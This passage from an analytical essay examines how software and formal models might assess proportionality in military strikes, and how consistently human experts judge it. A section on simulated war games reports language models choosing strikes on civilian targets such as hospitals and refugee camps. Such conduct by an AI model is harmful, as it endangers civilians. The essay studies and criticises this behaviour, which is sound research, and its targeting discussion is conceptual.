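Commanders hesitate more when they expect to kill children. Van den Boogaard finds no basis for this in the proportionality rule and attributes it to the commanders' wish to live with themselves afterwards and to the public reaction. Article 77 of *Additional Protocol I* does give children special respect and protection, so counting their deaths more heavily would suit the treaty's general approach. But the drafters did not write this weighting into the proportionality rule, so it seems safer to treat the extra restraint as a policy that a force may adopt.

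Giving children more weight can leave other civilians less protected, depending on how the force applies the policy. Suppose a force refers strikes to a higher commander when the expected civilian deaths exceed ten, and decides to count each child as two people. A strike expected to kill six children and three adults now counts as 15 deaths instead of nine, so it needs approval when it previously did not. Adults are no less protected. But if the force then raises the limit to 15 because it is referring too many strikes, a local commander can approve a strike expected to kill 14 adults, which previously needed higher approval. A tool can avoid this problem by reporting the ages separately ("nine deaths, six of them children") and leaving the weighting to the commander.

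### Three claims about the comparison

People often compare unlike things, as when a patient decides whether a few more years of life are worth a painful operation, or a town council chooses between a park and a road. This weakens the argument against calculation if it means that nobody can compare civilian harm with military advantage. The argument combines three separate claims: that the two sides have no common unit, that nobody can rank them, and that there is no single right answer.

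Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, but some comparisons don't need one. If the noon strike were as likely to destroy the command post as the night strike, three expected casualties would be better than 12. Software can do this kind of sorting well, going through hundreds of combinations of weapon, angle and time and discarding each one that does more harm than another for no greater military advantage.

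A program cannot choose among the remaining options without a further assumption. Suppose the night strike has a 90% chance of destroying the post and the noon strike has a 60% chance. Choosing the night strike means accepting nine more casualties for an extra 30 percentage points, or about one casualty for every three points. A program that ranks the night strike first therefore treats a gain of about three points as worth at least one more casualty.

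Part of the difficulty is moral and would remain even if harm and advantage had a common unit and every quantity were known. An expert in Quebec described an attack meant to stop the enemy from killing civilians, so that both sides of the comparison consist of civilian lives. A commander who could save 15 people by killing 12 others would still have to decide whether to do it.

Civilian harm and military advantage can sometimes be ranked against each other without a common unit. If they never could be, no commander could knowingly obey or break the proportionality rule. Israel's High Court of Justice gave the example of a sniper firing at soldiers or civilians from his porch. It considered shooting back proportionate even if a civilian might be hit, but not bombing the building from the air and harming scores of residents and passers-by. The ICTY prosecutor's committee gave another clear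 case, in which bombing an ammunition dump does not become unlawful because a farmer is ploughing a nearby field. Its example of a clearly unlawful attack, on a refugee camp where people knit socks for soldiers, is less useful because such a camp would hardly be a military objective in the first place.

Clear cases also narrow down the hard ones. Suppose an officer is sure that destroying the command post would justify five casualties but not 30. The officer is then committed to valuing the post at somewhere between five and 30 casualties. A program that sets the value at ten will reject the night strike, with its 12 casualties, and a program that sets it at 20 will approve it, although both values are consistent with the officer's judgments. A tool could reasonably warn the officer about a plan expected to cause 50 casualties, but its answer for the night strike would depend on a number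 that nobody has justified.

In this middle range, it is plausible that there is no single right answer. Van den Boogaard describes a zone in which reasonable commanders may differ without any of them breaking the law. Experts in Quebec discussed an attack expected to kill Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, then the leader of Islamic State, along with two junior commanders and about 15 civilians, and to damage a nearby school. The expert who raised the case saw no clear answer. Another wondered whether this showed that the legal standard was too imprecise, but most thought the law could work while leaving commanders some discretion.

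A commander who is torn over attacking the post when the estimate is 12 civilian casualties will probably still be torn at 11. If 12 casualties exactly balanced the value of the post, the lower estimate would settle the matter in favour of attacking. Philosophers use small improvements like this to show that two options can be hard to rank without being equal. More precise casualty estimates will therefore not always produce a decision. In such a case, a tool would be more useful if it showed how the result changes with the value placed on the target than if it printed "proportionate".

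An article in JURIST argues that this latitude can be abused. If proportionality depends on who interprets it, a government can declare its attacks "not excessive" and use the legal language to give them authority. A series of attacks excused in this way could conceal a wider attack on civilians. The danger is real, but a range of acceptable answers still excludes some. The width of that range matters a great deal, and experiments on how far experts disagree give some idea of it. Some of the experts in Quebec also wanted states to publish their targeting records after a war so that outsiders could compare decisions. Others thought this would reveal too much to future enemies.

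Rating harm and advantage in words instead of numbers still requires an exchange rate between them. Van den Boogaard proposes rating both sides as marginal, minor, medium, major or massive and comparing them in a grid. Someone has to decide which casualty figures count as "medium" and whether "medium" harm matches "medium" advantage. Wright gives the example that a force might call two to four casualties moderate and five or more substantial. Five casualties and 500 would then have the same label. Van den Boogaard accepts that such a grid can only guide a commander and must not authorise an attack, and he would add a common-sense check.

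His grid also contains a disputed legal judgement that a commander must always call off an attack with only a marginal advantage if it would cause any civilian harm. He argues that such an advantage is unlikely to be "concrete and direct". The experts in Quebec thought that even a small advantage could justify minimal damage to property. They seem to be right, since a small advantage can still be real and immediate, as when a strike destroys a single enemy truck and breaks a few windows.

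### Whether proportionality is already cost-benefit analysis

In *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*, Gunneflo and Noll (2023) argue that proportionality thinking and AI both build on cost-benefit analysis, and that both encourage people to quantify the world by collecting data about it. In their account, the two came together in American law, spread into American warfare and its decision-support systems, and from there into IHL. On this view, lawyers who describe the rule as a weighing of costs and benefits have made it easier to introduce decision-support software. The argument casts doubt on a common defence of human judgement, which holds that proportionality is qualitative and that software would distort it by introducing numbers.

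The lawyers' own vocabulary gives some support to treating proportionality as a calculation. The experts in Quebec divided the test into assigning values to each side and then comparing them, steps that could also describe a simple program. They said that a concrete advantage must be "quantifiable", and the British military manual uses the same word. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, a chapter published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, makes the related argument that the military use of AI "mechanises" the indeterminate parts of targeting law.

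IHL differs from strict cost-benefit analysis, which assigns a price to every effect and justifies any action whose benefits exceed its costs. IHL sets no such prices, and it forbids some acts, such as attacking civilians directly, whatever the benefit.

Gunneflo and Noll call proportionality a "master norm" that has grown from a limited space for discretion into a general search for compromise and now remakes other rules "by stealth". If they are right, rules that set fixed limits are less secure than they look. The inequality that Schmitt and Schauss propose for doubtful targets seems to be an example of this change, since it turns the presumption of civilian status into a trade-off.

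Their argument is mainly about how lawyers came to think this way, and it does not show that quantification gives correct answers. Speaking about costs and benefits does not establish a rate for converting civilian harm into military advantage. But this habit explains why commanders and lawyers might accept a computed result without noticing that someone had to choose the rate. Researchers have already built systems that compute such results. *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (2022), for example, presents a weighting model for comparing harm with advantage.

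The Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments in military* summarises Taylor Woodcock's firmer conclusion that AI is unfit to make proportionality assessments, above all because they require value judgements that weigh human lives against military gain. This is a good reason not to let software decide whether the night strike is excessive, but a much weaker objection to using software to estimate how many people are at home or to find a way to destroy the post with fewer of them at risk.

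## Attempts to compute proportionality

Some researchers have nevertheless written the comparison between harm and advantage as a formula that a computer can run. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023) give one of the most explicit versions in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*. They describe a hypothetical system of separate modules that the commander can choose between. A commander could use it only for advice on proportionality, or give a drone just the module that minimises harm. They hold that the commander remains legally responsible for the attack either way.

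### From a situation to a pair of scores

The system takes in intelligence about the situation and lists the possible attacks. Each entry combines a target, a weapon and a method of delivery, so the night strike and the noon strike on the apartment block would be two entries. A filter then removes attacks aimed at unlawful targets. Zurek and colleagues assume that this filter works, though they accept that a filter to identify civilians who join in the fighting would be much harder to build than one to tell military aircraft from civilian ones.

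For each remaining attack, the system predicts the possible results and gives each one a probability. It scores every result for military advantage and again for the welfare of civilians. It then works out an average for each score:

expected score = sum of (probability of each result × score of that result)

Suppose that destroying the command post is worth 10 points of advantage. The night strike is certain to destroy it, so its expected advantage is 10. The noon strike has an 80% chance, so its expected advantage is 8. At night the families are at home, and the harm scores 12 points. At noon there is an 80% chance that most of them are out, in which case the harm scores 3, and a 20% chance that they are in, in which case it scores 8. The expected harm at noon is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 8 = 4. (These are invented points on a scale, not numbers of casualties.)

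The system ignores results whose probability is below a threshold meant to represent a "reasonable chance". Zurek and colleagues do not specify the threshold. If it were 15%, the system would ignore a 10% chance that ammunition in the basement explodes and kills 48 people, so even this technical setting affects which dangers the commander sees.

### The coefficient p

The proportionality test uses a coefficient, p, to mark the point at which harm becomes excessive. As published, an attack passes the test if:

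expected advantage ≤ p × expected civilian welfare

The test correctly makes an attack less likely to pass as harm rises, because harm lowers the welfare score. But it also makes an attack less likely to pass as military advantage rises, which is backwards. If the command post became twice as important and nothing else changed, a strike that had passed the test could now fail it.

This is probably a slip, because the accompanying text describes p as a limit on harm relative to advantage. The same three researchers had the formula right in an earlier paper. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, treat an attack as legal if harm divided by advantage is no greater than p. That is the same as:

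expected harm ≤ p × expected advantage

With this version, the apartment case comes out as follows.

| | Expected harm | Limit at p = 1 | Limit at p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night strike | 12 | 10 (fails) | 15 (passes) |
| Noon strike | 4 | 8 (passes) | 12 (passes) |

The night strike passes once p reaches 1.2. It would also pass at p = 1 if the command post were worth 12 points instead of 10. The law does not specify p or the scores.

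A value of p means nothing without the scales that go with it. If a staff switched to a harm scale with twice as many points, every harm score would double, and p would have to double to give the same answers. An order to use p = 1 would therefore not restrain a force that could set its own scores.

Philosophers have occasionally proposed an exchange rate for a narrow type of case. Zając (2023), who examines how autonomous weapons could comply with proportionality, quotes Thomas Hurka's view that a nation must trade its soldiers' lives against those of enemy civilians at roughly one to one. Zając applies this to an American captain who, under fire with two wounded men, shot missiles at a building he knew contained a mother and her child. Hurka's rate would allow the attack if the two men would otherwise have died, but not if the building had held two mothers with two children each. This is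 a moral argument rather than a legal one, and it applies only when there are lives on both sides, so it can't be used to value a military objective such as a command post.

Zurek and colleagues describe the welfare score as inversely proportional to harm, which, read literally, gives a strike that kills 12 people a score of 1/12. In the ammunition case, there was a 90% chance of eight deaths and a 10% chance of 48, for an average of 12. The average welfare score, however, is about 0.115, which corresponds to fewer than nine deaths. The possible disaster barely affects this score because 1/48 is already close to zero, and an even worse disaster could hardly lower it further. Zurek and colleagues may mean only that the score falls as harm rises. But a programmer who followed their words exactly would build a system that prefers a strike with a small risk of disaster to one that is certain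 to cause the same average number of deaths. The system would also have no score for a strike that harms nobody. Averaging the harm directly avoids both problems.

### Minimising harm

Kwik and colleagues express the separate duty to minimise harm as a ratio of harm to advantage, and the system chooses the attack with the lowest ratio. The night strike causes 1.2 points of harm per point of advantage and the noon strike causes 0.5, so the system chooses the noon strike.

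These attempts use a ratio between harm and military advantage because the law requires only feasible precautions. If a precaution would sacrifice too much advantage, the commander may choose an option that balances the two better. The calculation has to include advantage because ranking attacks by harm alone would always put the weakest one first.

But the attack with the best ratio can cause more harm than another option. Suppose a larger bomb at noon would also destroy a depot next door, for an advantage of 20 and a harm of 8. Its ratio is 0.4, so the system prefers it to the ordinary noon strike, although it does twice as much harm. If the commander needs only the command post destroyed, the extra harm serves no purpose that anyone had set. A method closer to the treaty would be to decide first what the attack must achieve and then look for the least harmful way to achieve it.

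A trivial attack can also have the best ratio. Cutting the post's telephone line might bring one point of advantage and 0.1 points of harm, a better ratio than any other option. To exclude such attacks, Zurek and colleagues include a separate test that removes those below the commander's minimum advantage. However, they apply every test to the full list and require an attack to pass them all. Because the telephone attack has the best ratio, all the others fail the minimisation test, and the telephone attack itself fails for bringing too little advantage. No attacks remain, which in their account means that no lawful attack can achieve the commander's goals. Yet the noon strike could achieve them and passes every test except minimisation. Running the minimisation test last, on the attacks that have passed the rest, would fix this.

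Setting a minimum advantage and choosing the least harmful attack that reaches it would avoid the problems with the ratio, but the result would depend heavily on the minimum. The system selects the noon strike if the commander requires 8 points. If the commander requires 9, only the night strike qualifies, and at p = 1 the system rejects that too.

The model also includes the duty to choose, when several targets offer a similar advantage, the one whose attack endangers civilians least. In the 2023 version, this test applies only if the two advantage scores are exactly equal. It would not apply to two bridges that scored 8.0 and 8.1, even if attacking one of them would kill ten times as many people. The earlier paper's wording, "approximately equal", is closer to the treaty but requires someone to decide how large a difference to allow.

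Finally, the system takes the attacks that have passed every test and ranks them by military advantage, on the assumption that commanders will want the most useful lawful option. This ranking is not a problem if the minimisation test has already removed the more harmful attacks. But if a force switched that test off and set p at 1.5, the system would rank the night strike first, although it would cause three times as much harm as the noon strike.

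### Who assigns the scores

Zurek and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is scoring the attacks, not balancing the scores. Any commander would prefer five civilian deaths to ten, and a simple formula can express that preference. It is much less clear how much better or worse it is to destroy a museum and its art than a hotel with guests inside.

Zurek and colleagues suggest two ways to score predicted results. Experts could write a formula that uses facts such as the type of weapon and the number of people nearby. Or people could score a large set of predicted results, and a machine-learning program could learn from these examples to score new ones. In both cases human judgement influences the system indirectly, and they leave open whether that amounts to human control.

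Most of the difficulty lies in the scores, but choosing p involves the same judgement. A developer could multiply the advantage scores by p and then compare the two sides directly. That comparison would be easy only because the scoring had already settled how much civilian harm attacking the command post could justify.

Their proposal for transparency is less convincing. They want the legal tests to be explicit rules that people can inspect, but would allow less transparent methods, such as neural networks, for the predictions and scores. An officer or a court would need to know why the command post scored 10, which is harder to see than whether 12 is greater than 10.

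Zurek and colleagues reply that human commanders cannot explain in detail how they weigh each additional death either, and that the law asks only for a reasonable judgement. That is true, but a commander can at least answer questions about a particular strike, such as whether the post would still matter if the river crossing were postponed. A scoring program may also repeat the same mistake in thousands of strikes. *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* lists explainability and the "reasonable commander" standard among the main difficulties with using such models.

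Learning the scores from examples would also require a large set of properly solved cases, which Zając doubts that lawyers and military ethicists could currently provide. If the people labelling the cases disagreed, a program trained on the average of their labels might reproduce a view that none of them held.

### Models that learn or simulate the rule

Clara Maathuis of the Open University of the Netherlands has worked on a series of models that use different techniques for the same comparison. *Hybrid AI Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Scharringa, 2025) describes a model that combines a neural network with fuzzy logic, which lets a quantity belong partly to several categories. For example, twelve expected casualties might count as 60% "high" and 40% "low", so the classification does not jump from "low" to "high" when the estimate rises by one.

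The model applies rules written in words. Under one example rule, an attack that causes few injuries, many deaths and some damage to objects, for a very low military advantage, is highly disproportionate. The program calculates how well an attack fits each rule and averages the rules' results, giving more weight to the rules that fit better. During training, it adjusts where categories such as "high" begin and end.

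A simplified version with two rules shows how much the result depends on those boundaries. One rule scores high harm with low advantage as disproportionate (1), and the other scores low harm with high advantage as proportionate (0). Suppose the night strike's harm is 60% high and 40% low, and its advantage is 30% low and 70% high. It fits the first rule with a strength of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and the second with 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. The weighted average is 0.18 ÷ 0.46, or about 0.39, which is nearer to "proportionate". If training changes the categories so that the same 12 casualties count as 80% high and 20% low, the average rises to 0.63 and the same strike becomes "disproportionate".

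Maathuis and Scharringa tested four versions of their model. Two gave a yes-or-no answer on proportionality, and two used four grades, from proportionate to very highly disproportionate. One version of each kind counted psychological harm to civilians.

| Answer | Psychological harm | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two grades | Excluded | 72% |
| Two grades | Included | 64% |
| Four grades | Excluded | 61% |
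| Four grades | Included | 68% |

Maathuis and Scharringa infer that either a simple or a more advanced version models the assessment best, but the differences between versions could be due to chance. They do not say how many cases they used. If they tested each version on 100 cases, for example, random variation could move a result of 70% by about nine percentage points in either direction.

They also do not say who decided the correct answers or how. "Accuracy" here means agreement with those answers, so a score of 72% does not show that the model gets the law right 72% of the time. The score also depends on the mix of cases. If 70% of the test cases were disproportionate, a program that always answered "disproportionate" would score 70%. The direction of the errors also matters to a commander, because wrongly approving an attack can kill people.

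*Tackling Uncertainty Through Probabilistic Modelling of Proportionality in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Chockalingam, 2023) treats harm and advantage as separate components and uses probabilities to deal with uncertainty. In a Bayesian network, a common kind of probabilistic model, a table might give a 90% chance that an attack with high harm and low advantage is disproportionate. Someone has to supply that figure, and it could mean that nine out of ten experts would reject the attack or that one expert is fairly sure. The probability that families are at home is different because someone could check whether they are.

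Maathuis's *Agent-Based Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* simulates how decision-makers interact with their surroundings and with changing intelligence. Maathuis drew on published research and expertise in the field to design the model, and refined it by running it through multiple scenarios. Such a simulation could help military staff see how a late report about civilians affects a decision. It cannot show that the simulated decisions are correct, because the simulated officers follow the designer's rules.

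Other models in the series start from expert rules and use a learning algorithm to reproduce them. *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations based on SARSA and PPO Models* uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error in response to rewards. Maathuis's *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* uses Q-learning, another reinforcement-learning method. Maathuis's *Genetic Algorithms for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* uses a method that repeatedly varies and selects candidate solutions. Its model turns levels of injury, death, damage to objects and military advantage into a yes-or-no answer.

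It is unclear what the learning adds. With three levels each for injury and death, two for damage and five for advantage, there are only 90 combinations. A panel of lawyers could answer each one in an afternoon, and anyone could then read the answers and object to them. A learning program that follows the panel's rules perfectly will produce the same 90 answers. It could be more useful in cases that the rules do not cover, but nobody has said what the right answers are in those cases.

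Computing power may be better used to show how uncertain the inputs are. Maathuis's *System Dynamics Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* links harm and advantage through feedback loops and uses Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with randomly varied inputs. If the night strike passed in 950 of 1,000 runs at p = 1.5 but in only 400 at p = 1.2, a commander would learn that the result depended heavily on p, but would still have to choose its value.

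### Letting people judge in advance

Zając does not think that software can judge whether harm is excessive, because this takes a human level of understanding. He asks instead whether people can make that judgement before they deploy an autonomous weapon, and suggests three ways they might. He writes about the ethical principle of proportionality but uses its legal wording.

The simplest way to avoid having an autonomous weapon weigh civilian deaths against military advantage is to use it only where there are no civilians. Zając thinks this would still allow its use in most naval combat, nearly all air-to-air combat and some fighting in deserts, jungles and polar regions. Critics have said that such a limit would make autonomous weapons pointlessly expensive, but he replies that military planners want them most for control of the air and sea. An autonomous weapon might also take risks to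 spare civilians that a force could hardly demand of a human crew, such as waiting for the enemy to fire first.

Where civilians are present, a commander could judge a specific strike in advance. Before a strike on a command post, for example, the commander would study the target, decide how much civilian harm its destruction could justify, and set that amount as the weapon's limit. On arrival, the weapon would estimate the harm and attack only if the estimate was within the limit. Zając compares this to a pilot carrying out a strike that a general has already approved. He adds that, unlike software, a pilot may want the strike to go ahead and therefore underestimate the harm.

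The commander's judgement would soon go out of date. A railway line that supplies the enemy will probably be just as important tomorrow, but a building at the centre of the enemy's defences may lose its importance within an hour. Zając would therefore set an expiry time for each approval. Approval for the night strike might need to expire before morning, when the post could move. He accepts that a weapon that has lost contact may act on outdated orders, as a pilot without radio contact might.

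Under Zając's most controversial proposal, commanders would decide every few days how many civilian deaths would be acceptable for destroying each target of a given type, such as an enemy tank, in a particular sector. The weapon would then look for targets of that type and attack any that it could destroy within that limit.

One objection is that nobody can know a target's value in advance. Zając replies that destroying a working tank nearly always weakens the enemy to some extent. The preset value would reflect only this minimum effect, not any extra importance of a particular tank, so the weapon should usually be more cautious than a human crew. It might attack a broken-down tank for no benefit, and he says commanders would have to allow for such mistakes.

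Others object to stating that a factory is worth a certain number of civilians. Zając agrees that nobody can defend an exact figure such as 241. But he thinks reasonable people would agree that killing 100 civilians to destroy a tank is excessive in an overwhelming number of situations, and that killing one usually is not. He also compares such figures to the rules doctors and ethicists drew up for distributing COVID vaccines, a task few people would have wanted to leave to a local doctor's intuition.

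His reply shows that some answers are clearly wrong, but the weapon needs a single number, and he has narrowed it only to somewhere between 1 and 100. A force could choose a number near the bottom of that range. That would suit the stricter standard that Zając attributes to Adil Haque, under which attackers should hold back unless an attack is clearly proportionate. But the method would also allow another force to choose 50.

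The price tag also differs from the casualty cut-off values that American forces used. Those values determined who made the judgement, and an officer whose estimate fell below the limit still had to consider whether the harm was excessive. In the same situation, an autonomous weapon with a price tag would attack without further assessment, so the number would replace the judgement.

A preset limit on civilian deaths does not ensure that an autonomous weapon minimises harm. Suppose the limit is three deaths and a tank is driving through a village, where an attack would probably kill two civilians. In ten minutes the tank will reach an empty road. Attacking in the village would be within the limit, but the duty to take precautions would normally require waiting. The weapon would need another program to identify such cases, and that program would have to estimate how likely the tank was to escape.

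### Language models in simulated wars

The models described so far have an explicit rule or scoring method. Large language models usually have no such formula for proportionality, so researchers have to infer their tendencies from their output. These tendencies matter in practice because American defence programmes such as Thunderforge are developing language models to draft military plans and suggest courses of action.

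In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1 in 90 simulated crises, 30 for each model. The crises were set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. In each simulation, one model controlled six fictional countries for 14 turns. Every turn, each country could choose three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to air strikes.

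Five of the actions were strikes on military targets, five were on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp, and five were on "dual-use" targets, such as bridges and power stations, which serve both civilians and the military. In law, a dual-use target is either a military objective or it is not, but attacking one often raises questions of proportionality. Drinkall gave each civilian and dual-use strike a fixed casualty figure, which was the average toll of three real attacks from the previous ten years. The figures ranged from five for a bridge to 221 for a residential city.

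Drinkall counted the strikes on civilian targets and on dual-use targets. He also calculated the average casualty figure for these strikes and the highest figure in each simulation.

| | LLaMA 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any strike on a civilian target | 67% | about 33% | 17% |
| Strikes on civilian targets per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Strikes on dual-use targets per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

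LLaMA was significantly more likely than GPT-4o or Gemini to strike a civilian target at least once in a simulation. The number of such strikes differed significantly only between LLaMA and Gemini. LLaMA's average and highest casualty figures were also significantly higher than GPT-4o's. The models did not differ significantly in how often they chose dual-use targets. Across all three models, the average casualty figure rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, which suggests that a short test could miss the worst behaviour.

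Six countries taking three actions in each of 14 turns could take 252 actions, and LLaMA's choices of civilian targets amounted to at most about 1.4% of that number. But a human planner who proposed bombing a refugee camp even that rarely would be dismissed. Drinkall acknowledges that the setting may also have encouraged violence, because half of the available actions were strikes. All three models are now several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about the models that a force would use today.

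The benchmark mainly tests distinction. An attack aimed at a hospital that is not a military objective is unlawful whatever advantage it brings, so the question of proportionality does not arise. To test proportionality, an experiment has to measure the expected advantage, and none of Drinkall's four measures does. The strikes on military targets also have no casualty figure, so an attack on a command bunker with families living above it, a typical proportionality case, would count as harmless.

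The average casualty figure can also mislead. Suppose one model bombs a hospital, with a figure of 210, and 20 bridges, with a figure of five each, for an average of about 15. Another bombs only railway stations, with a figure of 30 each. The averages make the second model look twice as willing to harm civilians, even though the first bombed a hospital. Drinkall presents the figures as a way to compare models, not to predict real casualties, but even for a comparison readers need the list of targets as well.

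Drinkall also describes a 2025 benchmark in which Mavi and colleagues gave language models unlawful targeting orders and recorded whether they refused. The benchmark is a useful test of obvious violations, but it cannot measure how a model handles a lawful target with civilians nearby, where either refusing or agreeing may be a mistake.

A direct test of proportionality could present a model with the same strike on a command post many times, changing one fact at a time. The number of people at risk might be 3, 12 or 50, and the river crossing might be tomorrow or a month away. Researchers could find mistakes without knowing the correct answer to every case. A model that rejected the strike with 12 people at risk but approved it with 50, all else equal, would be wrong on any view of the law. So would a model whose answer never changed when the crossing was postponed and the post had lost nearly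 all its military value. They could also offer the noon strike alongside the night strike, and see whether the model ever proposed the noon strike when it was not offered.

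## How consistently people judge proportionality

Researchers have tested people in much the same way, by changing one fact about a strike and seeing whether their verdict changes. The results matter because critics of decision-support software often defend the human judgement it would displace. If experienced officers and lawyers give very different answers to the same question, that judgement is less dependable than its defenders suggest, and a formula that always gives the same answer becomes more attractive.

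### How many deaths for an enemy headquarters

In *Unreliable protection*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020) presented two hypothetical attacks to 289 academics from 11 countries who work on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. In both cases, a country is defending itself against an unjustified invasion. The target in the first is the enemy's general headquarters, and bombing it would have considerable strategic value. The target in the second is a fairly small air base, one of the enemy's three. Civilians live close to both targets, the opportunity will probably be gone by the next day, and there is no way to gain the same advantage with less harm.

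Participants who considered the target legitimate then chose one of four answers. They could say that the attack was permissible only if it killed no civilians, that it was permissible almost regardless of how many civilians it killed, that it was permissible up to a number of civilian deaths they had to name, or that they could not give a reasoned answer.

No experiment can show that a value judgement is true, so the researchers looked for three signs of reliability. People in the same group should broadly agree. They should accept more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base. Irrelevant details, such as which target they read about first, should not affect their answers.

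The academics and officers did well on the second test. On average, they accepted more deaths for the more valuable target, and they chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did. The number of deaths the public accepted did not differ reliably between the targets. This result may not hold for the public in general, because *Not Just a War Theory*, a separate study of American opinion, found people less willing to kill foreign civilians when the military advantage was lower.

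Agreement was poor in every group. *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019) gives the figures for people who named a number.

| Maximum acceptable deaths | Academics | Officers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters: median | 125 | 50 | 47.5 |
| Headquarters: middle half of answers | 50 to 500 | 30 to 200 | 10 to 100 |
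| Air base: median | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Air base: middle half of answers | 15 to 100 | 20 to 100 | 12 to 100 |

A quarter of these academics would accept no more than 50 civilian deaths in a strike on the headquarters, and another quarter would accept 500 or more. If the strike were expected to kill 125 civilians, two academics picked at random would disagree about half the time over whether to accept it. A few enormous answers pulled the officers' average for the same strike up to 11,448, so a program trained on the average of such answers would mostly reflect those few people.

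Statman and colleagues proposed a fairly lenient standard for agreement, under which the range of the middle half of a group's answers should be no wider than the group's median. A group with a median of 100 and a middle half from 50 to 150 would pass. No group met the standard, even after the researchers separated Americans from others. Academics from outside the United States came closest, with a range 1.15 times the median for the headquarters. For American officers, the range was 5.43 times the median.

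The true disagreement is probably wider, because these figures leave out everyone who chose "no deaths" or "almost any number". Only 66 of the 289 academics and 99 of the 234 officers named a number for the headquarters.

Nationality made a large difference. American academics and officers accepted more deaths than their foreign counterparts and agreed less among themselves. For the headquarters, the middle half of the American officers' answers spanned 950 deaths, compared with 83 for the Israelis. People distinguish less finely between large numbers than between small ones, which may explain part of the Americans' wider spread. *Study Reveals*, an article from the Israel Democracy Institute, highlights the finding that Israeli officers were less tolerant of civilian casualties. But the officers were answering hypothetical questions, years before the limits that newspapers reported in Gaza,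 so their answers do not show how either army fights.

The evidence on bias is weaker than the evidence on disagreement. Some participants read that the army expected about 30 civilian deaths, which could act as an anchor. Others read about an attack that had already killed 30. Statman and colleagues conclude that irrelevant details influenced the academics and the public but not the officers. However, their statistical tables show that the effects on the academics and the public are small enough to be due to chance or only just distinguishable from it. The officers' results are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. The experiment therefore gives little support to Dorsey's worry that casualty limits act as anchors. It does not refute that worry, partly because a forecast of 30 deaths may influence an officer less than a limit of 30 set by a superior.

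### Why the answers differ

Mordechai Kremnitzer, an Israeli legal scholar who replied to the study, attributes the disagreement to the vagueness of the rule, conflicting moral intuitions and different estimates of the military advantage. The military advantage is partly a question of fact. One officer might think that losing its headquarters would paralyse the enemy for a week, while another expects a deputy to take over within an hour. They could name very different numbers even if they agreed on how much civilian harm a week of paralysis would justify. Because the scenarios described the value only as "considerable", the experiment cannot show how much of the disagreement came from different estimates of the advantage.

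The military lawyers Laurie Blank, Geoffrey Corn and Eric Jensen similarly objected that a scholar's questionnaire on collateral damage left out the tactical context and asked laypeople to judge results instead of decisions. The scholar replied in Just Security's *"Proportionate" Collateral Damage and Why We Should Care About What Civilians Think* that once a commander has considered all the context, someone must still decide how much loss of life a military gain can justify. A stripped-down scenario isolates that decision, which the scholar says is not a technical military one. This is a good defence of asking the public, but it works only if the participants all imagine the same military gain.

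An earlier experiment shows more clearly how facts and values combine. For *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016), Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon asked 331 Israeli lawyers and legal academics to assess a plan to kill suspected terrorists in Gaza. Each read one of 16 versions, which combined four purposes with four levels of risk to people's rights. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so differences in answers between versions show the effect of the facts.

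The lawyers' approval of the killing was 20 percentage points higher when its purpose was to prevent an attack than when it was to punish a past one. This fits the law, since punishment is not a military advantage. Moving the target's car from a city to a less populated area raised approval by 23.7 points. Other facts, such as whether the killing would prevent a severe attack or an ordinary one, made no clear difference, although the size of the threat seems central to the proportionality comparison.

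Participants' politics mattered at least as much as any single fact. After adjusting for the version each participant read and for characteristics such as age and religiosity, the researchers estimated that hawks would judge the plan proportionate 90.9% of the time, centrists 78.1% and doves 52.1%. The gap of about 39 percentage points between hawks and doves roughly equals the combined effect of all the changes that reduced the risk to rights. Political views were not randomly assigned, so something that accompanies them could account for part of the gap.

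Hawks and doves nevertheless responded to the facts in much the same way. Both groups were more likely to approve when the car was outside the city. They seemed to follow the same general approach from different starting points, as if using the same formula with different values of the coefficient p. Sulitzeanu-Kenan makes this comparison in the Israel Democracy Institute article, where he describes a coefficient that would convert military value into a permitted number of deaths. He says that "nobody can actually say what this number should be". The researchers had hoped that experts would help them find it.

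Later work suggests that the political gap is not specific to one enemy. *Left-Right Ideological Differences in Moral Judgments* (Elad-Strenger, Statman and Kessler) reports six studies in Israel and the United States on how many unintended civilian deaths people accept in a war of self-defence. According to Petrova (2026), in *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war*, people on the right accepted more deaths whether the enemy was a real rival, a strategic partner or an imaginary country. The gap remained when people judged as neutral observers, and one study found it during the outbreak of the Israel-Hamas war in 2023. Concern about harm and fairness explained more of the gap than group loyalty did. Telling people that their own political side accepted or rejected such deaths changed what they thought their side believed but not their own answers.

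The way a victim is described also affects people's judgements. *What I don't know can hurt you* (Danielson, Conway and Vonasch) reports five experiments, with 2,204 people in total, on whether a pilot should bomb a dangerous target if this would also kill a bystander. More than twice as many people endorsed the bombing when the bystander was unidentified as when they knew the bystander was an innocent civilian. Some difference is reasonable, because an unidentified person might be a fighter. But the treaty requires an attacker in doubt to treat that person as a civilian, so a screen that labels people "unidentified" could lead its users to give those people's deaths less weight than the law requires.

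### Judging a strike by its outcome

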